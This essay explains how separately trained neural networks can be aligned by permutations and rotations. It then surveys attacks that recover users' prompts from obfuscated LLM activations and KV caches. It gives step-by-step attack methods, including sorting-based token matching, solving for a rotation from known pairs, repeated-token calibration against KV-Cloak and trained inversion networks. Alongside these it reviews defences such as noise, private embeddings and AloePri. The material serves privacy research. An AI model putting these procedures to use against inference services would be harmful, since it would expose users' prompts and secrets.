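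Two networks can merge well without having the same basis. Brown and colleagues tested whether a low barrier meant that the networks had learned matching neurons by measuring how strongly the neurons' activities correlated after the best permutation. As the networks became wider, the barrier fell, but the correlation stayed nearly constant. They attribute the falling barrier to averaging noise over more neurons. Freezing a few early layers to be identical did bring the bases closer together.

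Transformers also allow rotations of the residual stream, so permutations alone might miss the best alignment. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues trained two six-layer GPT-2-style models and compared several ways of aligning them (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025).

| Alignment | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Learned permutations only | 1.58 |
| Permutations and a Procrustes rotation, both computed from the weights | 1.57 |
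| Learned permutations and a learned rotation | 0.41 |

An exact rotated copy would have no barrier after alignment. A barrier of 0.41 means that at the worst point on the line, the merged model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than we would expect from the original models. Theus and colleagues trained the last alignment to lower the merged model's loss, so the barrier measures how well the two models can merge rather than how similar they already were. The same method removed the barrier completely for small image transformers, but the work on wide networks shows that this doesn't prove they had the same circuits.

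### Comparing attention heads directly

Attention weights don't depend on the basis of the residual stream, so we can compare heads without fitting a rotation. Bali and colleagues matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run, measuring similarity by the cosine between their attention weights on the same prompts. A rotated copy would have a similarity of 1 in every layer. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but fell to 0.70 in a middle layer.

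The middle layers were the least stable in other models too, and longer prompts lowered the scores. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than others in the same layer, so we can't assume the differences are limited to heads the model doesn't use. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, made the heads considerably more stable.

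Heads can even do similar jobs at different depths, which no change of basis can explain. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used a statistical method to find the heads important for one task in six training runs of the same small transformer. These heads were all in the first layer in one run and all in the last two layers in another.

This may exaggerate the difference between the runs, because the first-layer heads mattered in both, although the method picked them in only one. In the run with late heads, switching those heads off cut the model's score from 0.526 to 0.273, while switching off the first-layer heads picked in the other run cut it to 0.251.

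### Models from different families

An ordinary Procrustes fit is harder between models with different tokenizers and widths, but the words they share can serve as matching examples. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the Jacobian lens to find the direction in a model's stream that most increases each word's score in the output. For each of 56 pairings of 17 language models, they fitted a rotation between the two models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. When the widths differed, the rotation acted only on the part of the space it could match.

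A vector that steers a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely. Murphy and Brostow compared such side effects of transferred vectors, across about 2,500 words, with those of the target model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for vectors transferred by rotation and 0.78 for vectors transferred by the best linear map they fitted. The rotation's correlation was therefore 92% of the linear map's, but this ratio does not measure how similar the models are.

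The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to the vectors for one half of an image in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's output then described an elephant in that half, although the photo showed a dog. In tests with several objects and language models, this worked 92% of the time. For image classifiers trained without text, rotated vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors.

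It isn't clear why a rotation works so well. The earlier proof showed that normalisation makes lengths and angles meaningful within each transformer, but not that these match between models. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small image classifier, rotation did no worse relative to a general linear map than before. They suggest that models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts, but leave this for others to test.

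*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that if two models learn by matching different views of the same thing, and the views they are given relate the same underlying states of the world, their representations agree up to a rotation. The theorem doesn't cover models that learn by predicting the next token.

How well two models match can also depend on whether we are reading a concept or trying to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria.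 *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that vectors that made a model answer in a particular language transferred well between two sizes of Gemma for some languages and poorly for others.

### Alignment without matching examples

All these methods require knowing which vectors correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't always necessary. It used text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector, with a million passages for one model and a different million for the other. Its method, vec2vec, trains a non-linear translator to produce vectors indistinguishable from real ones in the other space. The translator is also trained to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve similarities between vectors.

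The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.96 with the correct ones. For some pairs of models, the candidate nearest to the translated vector, out of 8,192, was always the right one. But several of those pairs were already so well aligned that the untranslated vectors matched perfectly too. Granite and GTR provide better evidence, because their untranslated vectors almost never matched, while the translated ones matched 99% of the time.

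The method was less reliable on text unlike its training data. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores came from a pair of models that already matched on ordinary text without translation. Even 1% is far above the rate expected by chance, about 0.01%.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar or better results with a linear map, and the procedure shows how one can find a rotation without matching examples:

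1. Group each model's vectors into clusters, and compute the similarities between the clusters within each model.
2. Pair up the clusters so that the two tables of similarities agree as closely as possible.
3. Describe every vector by its similarity to the paired clusters, and use these descriptions to find approximate matches for it in the other model.
4. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these approximate pairs.
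5. Apply the rotation, find better matches, and fit again.

The method needs about 60,000 vectors, compared with two million for vec2vec, and runs on an ordinary processor. The final map is only approximately orthogonal because the later rounds average several rotations. The method works because separately trained models roughly agree on which texts are similar. An exact rotated copy would agree perfectly with the original.

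## Recovering text from scrambled activations

If separately trained models are similar enough for researchers to translate between them, a scrambled copy of a public model should be even easier to match with the original. This is a problem for services that protect users by scrambling activations before sending them to a server, because the activations contain the whole prompt.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) measured how much ordinary activations reveal to someone who has the model. They took GPT-2 small's last-layer vectors for ten-token prompts and searched, one token at a time, for an input that would reproduce them. Their most thorough search recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly, and an earlier method, SIPIT, recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison of the two methods. Most mistakes involved common function words, while content words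 were almost always correct. An attacker can tell when a guess is wrong, because the wrong token doesn't reproduce the observed vector. The paper cites a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, two different prompts never produce the same last-layer vectors.

A reversible map doesn't remove any of this information. It can protect the prompt only by making the information harder to use.

### Why a server sees permuted activations

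Cryptographers can hide activations much more thoroughly. In secret sharing, one party might hold 52 and another −45, and only the sum, 7, is meaningful. If both parties double their shares, the sum doubles to 14, as it should. But nonlinear functions like ReLU can't be applied to each share separately. ReLU would turn the shares into 52 and 0, which add up to 52 instead of 7. Cryptographic methods can compute these functions, but slowly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about eight minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-weight Llama.

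Permutation-based schemes avoid the delay by showing one party the real values in shuffled order. ReLU acts on each value separately, so that party can apply it without knowing the order, and whoever holds the permutation can then undo the shuffle. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) examines three such schemes from 2024.

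PermLLM, which inspired Florencio and Barton's tokenizer, reveals shuffled values only at the nonlinear steps. For a prompt with N tokens and d coordinates per token, it can shuffle all Nd values together before the MLP's activation function. Softmax and normalisation need each row's values to stay together, so at those steps PermLLM shuffles the values within each row separately and then shuffles the rows.

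STIP involves a developer who owns the model, a server that runs it, and a user. The developer gives the server a model with permuted weights and gives the user the secret permutation. The user looks up the embeddings, permutes their coordinates, and sends them to the server.

Centaur builds on STIP. The permutations of the queries and keys cancel in STIP's attention scores, so Centaur adds secret sharing to most of the attention calculation. It still reveals permuted activations at the nonlinear steps.

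All three schemes rely partly on the argument that nobody could try every permutation. 768 coordinates have 768! permutations, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁴. If each of 50 tokens has its own permutation and the order of the tokens is also unknown, the number of possibilities has more than 94,000 digits.

### Why the number of permutations misleads

These numbers don't protect the token, because the attacker can identify it without finding the permutation. Suppose a server sees the vector (4, −1, 3). The public model gives (3, 4, −1) for "Mary" and (3, 2, 0) for "John". Sorting the observed vector gives (−1, 3, 4), the same as sorting the vector for "Mary", while sorting the one for "John" gives (0, 2, 3). Three coordinates have only six permutations and 768 have vastly more, but GPT-2 still has only about 50,000 tokens to compare.

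If the attacker does want the permutation, they can recover it from a single known vector whose coordinates are all different. They match the largest value before the shuffle to the largest value after it, then the second largest, and so on.

A rotation changes the sorted values, but the attacker can match vectors by length instead, and known pairs reveal the rotation itself. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the attacker knows that (5, 0) became (3, 4) and that (3, 4) became (−1.4, 4.8). Dividing the first result by 5 gives the first row of Q, (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting three times that row from the second result leaves (−3.2, 2.4), and dividing by 4 gives the second row, (−0.8, 0.6). In general, if the rows of X are d independent known vectors and the rows of Y are their scrambled versions, then XQ = Y and

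Q = X⁻¹Y.

This works for any invertible map, not just rotations. If the vectors contain small errors, the attacker can use more pairs and a Procrustes fit.

An attacker could get known pairs of text and activations by sending text through the same scrambled system. Users might also supply them by accident, for example by starting every conversation with the same standard instructions.

A transformation can also preserve quantities less obvious than lengths. SentinelLMs, a 2023 scheme, renumbers the vocabulary and applies a geometric transformation to the embeddings. Some of the researchers behind Lin and colleagues' 2026 paper broke it in 2024. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack used the differences between neighbouring coordinates, which the transformation preserves. As a simple illustration, adding 5 to every coordinate of (3, 4, 9)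 gives (8, 9, 14), but the differences are still 1 and 5. *DeepInvert* later tested SentinelLMs on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Just choosing the nearest public embedding recovered 95.0% of the tokens for BERT and 87.2% for RoBERTa, and stronger attacks recovered practically all of them.

### Guessing one token at a time

Thomas and colleagues extended the sorting idea to whole prompts. Their attacker has the public model and sees the permuted states of every token in a prompt at some layer.

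1. Run the public model up to that layer on every possible one-token prompt.
2. Sort the coordinates of each result, and find the one closest to the sorted state of the first token.
3. Keep that token, run the model on every two-token prompt that starts with it, and match the second state in the same way.
4. Continue until the prompt is complete.

The attack depends on the causal mask, which stops later tokens from affecting earlier states. The attacker can therefore confirm each token before guessing the next. For a 50-token prompt and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, this takes at most 6.4 million guesses, compared with about 10²⁵⁵ possible prompts. Trying the most likely tokens first reduces this to roughly 100 guesses per token, and the whole prompt then takes about two minutes.

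Shuffling the tokens adds little protection. The attacker compares each candidate with every remaining row, and only the first token's row should match the result of a one-token prompt. Rounding differs between computers, so the attack accepts close matches.

The researchers tested six layers of each model on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the attack recovered exactly.

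| What the attacker sees | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states | 100% | 99.7% to 100% |
| A separate permutation of each token's coordinates, with the tokens shuffled | 99.0% to 99.9% | 97.6% to 98.9% |

Thomas and colleagues themselves applied these permutations to the two models' states, so the table doesn't describe attacks on running copies of PermLLM, STIP or Centaur. PermLLM reveals the same kind of permuted states, so the result applies readily to it. In STIP and Centaur, the server doesn't receive the embedding matrix, which it would need to make its guesses. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse this matrix to produce their output, and the server does have the output matrix in permuted form. If a model doesn't reuse the matrix, the server could collect embeddings from repeated requests, but would still have to work out which word each one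 represents.

STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence. It implies that a randomly projected and permuted vector has, on average, no more distance correlation with the original vector than a single random weighted sum of the original's coordinates. Both papers conclude that the permuted states must be hard to reverse. But an attacker with a finite list of candidates only has to tell them apart, and one number can be enough for that. The theorem also treats each vector separately, so it doesn't cover attacks that use the links between tokens.

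Thomas and colleagues did not break unrestricted permutations, which can move any value to any token and any coordinate. I think these are harder to break because they prevent the attacker from checking one token at a time, not just because there are more of them. PermLLM uses this kind of permutation before the MLP's activation function, but it is still vulnerable because it exposes activations under weaker permutations at other steps in the same layer.

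### Adding noise

Exact matching needs fairly precise values, so adding noise is an obvious defence. Thomas and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B and measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which compares the recovered text with the original and equals 1 for a perfect copy. The scores below come from whichever layer leaked the most.

| Change | Recovery from ordinary states | Recovery with coordinates permuted and tokens shuffled | Model's benchmark score, compared with no change |
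|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Permuting the states and adding a small amount of noise defeated the attack without measurably reducing the model's performance. (The scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.) Neither permutation nor noise worked alone. The result is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one model, and the researchers warn that an improved version might succeed. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the same team reports that its attack remains effective against various permutation and noise-based defences, and proposes splitting the prompt's tokens among several parties instead.

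*DeepInvert* shows how an attacker can train a network to recover text from scrambled activations. The attacker knows the model's architecture and how the defence works, but not the user's secrets. To create labelled examples, the attacker scrambles known text with other random secrets, then trains the network to recover the tokens. The network also trains on the victim's unlabelled scrambled vectors, learning to give consistent predictions when parts of them are masked.

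The main target was ObfusLM, which renumbers the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens. On short film reviews with RoBERTa, the attack recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier method. The attacker in this test trained on the same scrambled sentences it wanted to read. Recovery fell to 54.5% when the attacker trained on 1,821 other sentences instead, and to 34.4% with no unlabelled sentences. The attack works because ObfusLM moves the embeddings but largely preserves the distances between them, which the model needs to work.

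Stronger noise stopped the attack but often made the model useless. On medical questions with Llama 3 8B, a defence called DPNR kept most of the answer quality, but the attack still recovered 95.3% of the tokens. Another, DP-Forward, reduced recovery to 8.4%, but the answers shared almost no words with the reference answers. The trade-off was less severe for simple classification. Some noise defences protected most of a film review's words while the model could still classify the review as positive or negative.

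### Calibrating with a repeated token

Attention needs the keys and values of earlier tokens, so servers store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Anyone who can read that cache might be able to recover prompts from it. KV-Cloak scrambles the cache in blocks of b tokens. If V is a block's table of values, with one row per token, KV-Cloak stores

C = SP(VM + A).

P shuffles the rows, S is an orthogonal matrix that mixes them, M rotates the coordinates, and A adds a marker vector a to a single row so that the rightful owner can undo the scrambling. KV-Cloak draws a new P for every block but reuses S, M and A. Its designers consider the b! possible shuffles the main barrier to recovering the content.

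*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng et al., 2026) gets around this barrier with a prompt that repeats one token. In models that don't add position vectors to the stream, a token's value vector in the first layer doesn't depend on its position. All the rows of V are therefore the same, so shuffling them changes nothing, and only the marker moves. In a block of three tokens, the six shuffles give three different results, one for each position of the marker. In a block of 16, about 2 × 10¹³ shuffles give only 16 results.

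The attacker has the public model, can submit prompts, and can read both its own cache and the victim's. The same secrets must protect both caches.

1. The attacker submits the repeated token until all b versions of the scrambled block have appeared.
2. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated rows and leaves Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)a, where sᵢ is a column of S. From these differences the attacker can work out a and then every column of S, though not their order.
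3. The attacker knows the repeated token's original value vector and uses it to find M. One vector wouldn't determine an arbitrary rotation, but KV-Cloak's M only turns coordinates in pairs, and one known point in each plane gives the angle.
4. The attacker undoes S and M in the victim's blocks and looks up each row in a table of first-layer value vectors for every token in the public model.

On 3,000 real chat prompts, the attack recovered every token in every setting tested on graphics processors. The models had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and the paper gives the number of models as nine in one place and eleven in another. The attack doesn't recover the order of the tokens within a block, so Yi and colleagues used a language model to guess it. On 602 prompts, the embeddings of the reconstructed and original texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947.

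Tokens recovered without their order can still expose a user's secrets. In 100 made-up cases, the researchers gave a program 100 candidates for a secret such as a password or card number. The program picked the right one 97.5% of the time from the unordered tokens alone.

The attack does not transfer to other users' blocks if KV-Cloak changes its row secrets in between. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services would let an attacker and a victim share secrets, so the 100% figure applies only when the two share secrets. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability. The same collapse in the number of states occurs in PermLLM.

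Ordinary encryption can protect a stored cache, because nobody has to compute with the cache while it is in storage. Yi and colleagues propose a system that encrypts it. This wouldn't help when a server has to run the model on the user's activations.

### ConjFormer hides the embeddings as well as the basis

ConjFormer, the system in *Privacy from Symmetry*, uses rotation more carefully. The client keeps the embedding and output matrices and gives the server the rest of the model with rotated weights. For each prompt, the client looks up the embeddings, rotates them, and sends them to the server. The server runs the layers and returns a rotated result, which the client rotates back and converts into a prediction. To make the rotation exact, Yukhimchuk and colleagues give every normalisation step a single learned scale instead of one per coordinate.

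In the tests, the server has the original public weights, the scrambled weights and all the rotated activations. It doesn't have the client's embedding matrix, because the client first fine-tunes the model in private.

This fine-tuning is crucial because, if the client uses the public embeddings, the server can identify nearly 100% of tokens by vector length alone. After fine-tuning, the same attack recovered none. The fine-tuning used a high learning rate so that the weights would move far enough from their public values.

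An attacker can also try to recover the rotation from the weights. Within each layer, ConjFormer applies another secret rotation to the queries and keys, but this cancels when the attacker multiplies the layer's query and key matrices. The attacker can then search for the one rotation that best aligns these products with the public ones across all layers. On three sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, the correct token was among this attack's ten best guesses at most 1.3% of the time. Without rotation, looking for the nearest public embedding succeeded 16.8% to 39.3% of the time, even after fine-tuning. Rotation therefore adds protection once the embeddings are private, at least against these attacks.

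*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) attacks a different scheme, which secretly permutes a model's weights. Because the fine-tuned model stays close to its public version, the attack can recover the permutation by matching the columns of its weights with the public ones. Its goal is to steal the model rather than read prompts, but it exploits the same closeness that ConjFormer's high learning rate is meant to avoid.

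ConjFormer's evaluation uses only 128 random tokens per seed and doesn't cover every way of finding the basis. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the secrets or letting the server learn some of the plaintext could allow stronger attacks. In the Llama version, the server might not need to find the rotation, because a token's rotated embedding is the same wherever it appears. If the server already knew the text of one prompt, it could match each token to its rotated embedding and recognize those tokens in other prompts. Methods that align models without matching examples might also be worth trying on a large collection of a client's vectors.

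### AloePri adds noise and secret token numbers

Lin and colleagues designed AloePri, which combines several defences. The client secretly renumbers the vocabulary, adds noise to the embedding and output matrices, and reorders both to match the new numbers. It then transforms the weights throughout the model and uploads them once. After that, the client sends only renumbered tokens, and the server can run the model with ordinary software.

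AloePri adds noise to the embeddings that is as large as their usual variation. It also maps the residual stream into a space with 256 extra coordinates, which give the map many possible inverses, so different weight matrices can use different ones. Because the map isn't a pure rotation, it doesn't preserve the length that normalisation needs. AloePri corrects for the average change in length, which leaves a small error on each input. It also shuffles the attention heads and MLP neurons. It swaps some of the planes that rotary encoding turns, but only within small groups, which has little effect on accuracy.

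The largest test used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 91.72% to 90.67%. Accuracy fell most on questions about everyday physics, from 83.84% to 80.96%, and the score on a programming test rose slightly. Lin and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 0% to 3.5%.

An attack that sorts and matches the weights recovered 4.8% of tokens from this model. Across models, the rate ranged from 2.6% on Llama 3 8B to 25.1% on Qwen3-14B, so "under 5%" doesn't hold for AloePri in general. Personal details such as names and phone numbers were safer, and the attack recovered less than 3% of them from every model.

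Another test shows what some of the ingredients contribute. Here the attacker trains a network to recover tokens from the model's internal values.

| Protection | Tokens recovered from attention scores | Tokens recovered from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.14% | 40.0% |
| Noise and secret matrices | 87.14% | 0.82% |
| Noise, secret matrices, and shuffled heads and planes | 0% | 0% |

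The secret matrices made the residual stream nearly useless to this attacker but didn't protect the attention scores, because the matrices cancel before the model computes the scores. Shuffling the heads and planes then stopped the attack on the scores too. A useful next test would use an attacker who first matches the heads by their behaviour, since reordering the heads doesn't remove their patterns.

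The amount of noise also affected recovery. When the researchers halved the noise in the embeddings of Qwen2.5-14B, the matching attack recovered more than 30% of tokens, compared with 13.5% in their main test of that model.

Because the token numbers stay the same for every prompt, Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who matches tokens by frequency, using medical text from the same dataset as the client's. The correct word was among the attacker's 100 best guesses for 16.5% of tokens, and among the ten best for 3.2%. They didn't test a server that knows the text of some prompts, which could match each token number in those prompts to the correct word despite the noise and the matrices.

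*DeepInvert* appeared five months after AloePri but didn't test it, because there was no open-source implementation. No other paper seems to have tested it independently by December 2026. An independent test would be especially useful because several of AloePri's designers also worked on ObfusLM, which resisted attacks fairly well until *DeepInvert*. Lin and colleagues say that AloePri is meant to resist only attackers with realistic limits.

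### Which ingredient protects the prompt?

A change of basis alone gives very little protection against someone who has the public model. It stops the simplest attack, which compares scrambled vectors directly with public ones, but the attacker can compare sorted values or lengths instead. The number of possible maps doesn't help, because the attacker never searches through them.

Withholding anchors, the vectors whose meaning is known in the scrambled basis, protects the text much more. An attack using vector lengths recovered nearly all the text from ConjFormer with public embeddings, but none after the client replaced them with private ones. AloePri's secret token numbers serve a similar purpose, but only because noise and secret matrices make it harder to match the renumbered embeddings with the public ones. This protection can weaken as the server learns what some users wrote.

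Fresh secrets limit how much an attacker can learn from one prompt and use on another. They would have protected KV-Cloak's other users, but they don't stop attacks that never need the secret. For example, PermLLM draws new permutations for every run, but sorting the values undoes each one. A good scheme therefore needs fresh secrets to protect against calibration and an absence of anchors to protect against matching. For ConjFormer and AloePri, changing the secrets means transforming the weights and uploading them again, which could take a lot of computation and bandwidth for a large model.

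Noise makes both kinds of attack harder because it blurs the quantities that a change of basis preserves. It is the only one of these ingredients that removes information, so it can also damage the model. AloePri reports a good balance between resisting attacks and preserving the model's performance, but that result most needs independent confirmation.

### Reading a prompt without understanding the model

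An attacker can recover a prompt without learning anything about the model's circuits. The attack by Thomas and colleagues uses the public model only to calculate states for candidate tokens, so it would recover the sentence about John and Mary without any knowledge of name movers.

Circuit analysis can also succeed when the prompt stays secret, for example when the host sees only renumbered tokens. A ConjFormer server could find the heads that respond to the repeated name, but without the output matrix it couldn't tell that they affect the choice between "John" and "Mary".

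An AloePri server has a scrambled output matrix, so it could also trace which heads favour one token number over another, although the added noise might alter the circuit slightly.

Attention scores let a server study heads without reading any words, but in AloePri's test they also revealed 87% of the tokens until the designers shuffled the heads and planes. An auditor could still identify each shuffled head from what it does. If a scheme used secret sharing to hide the scores completely, neither the attacker nor the auditor could use them.
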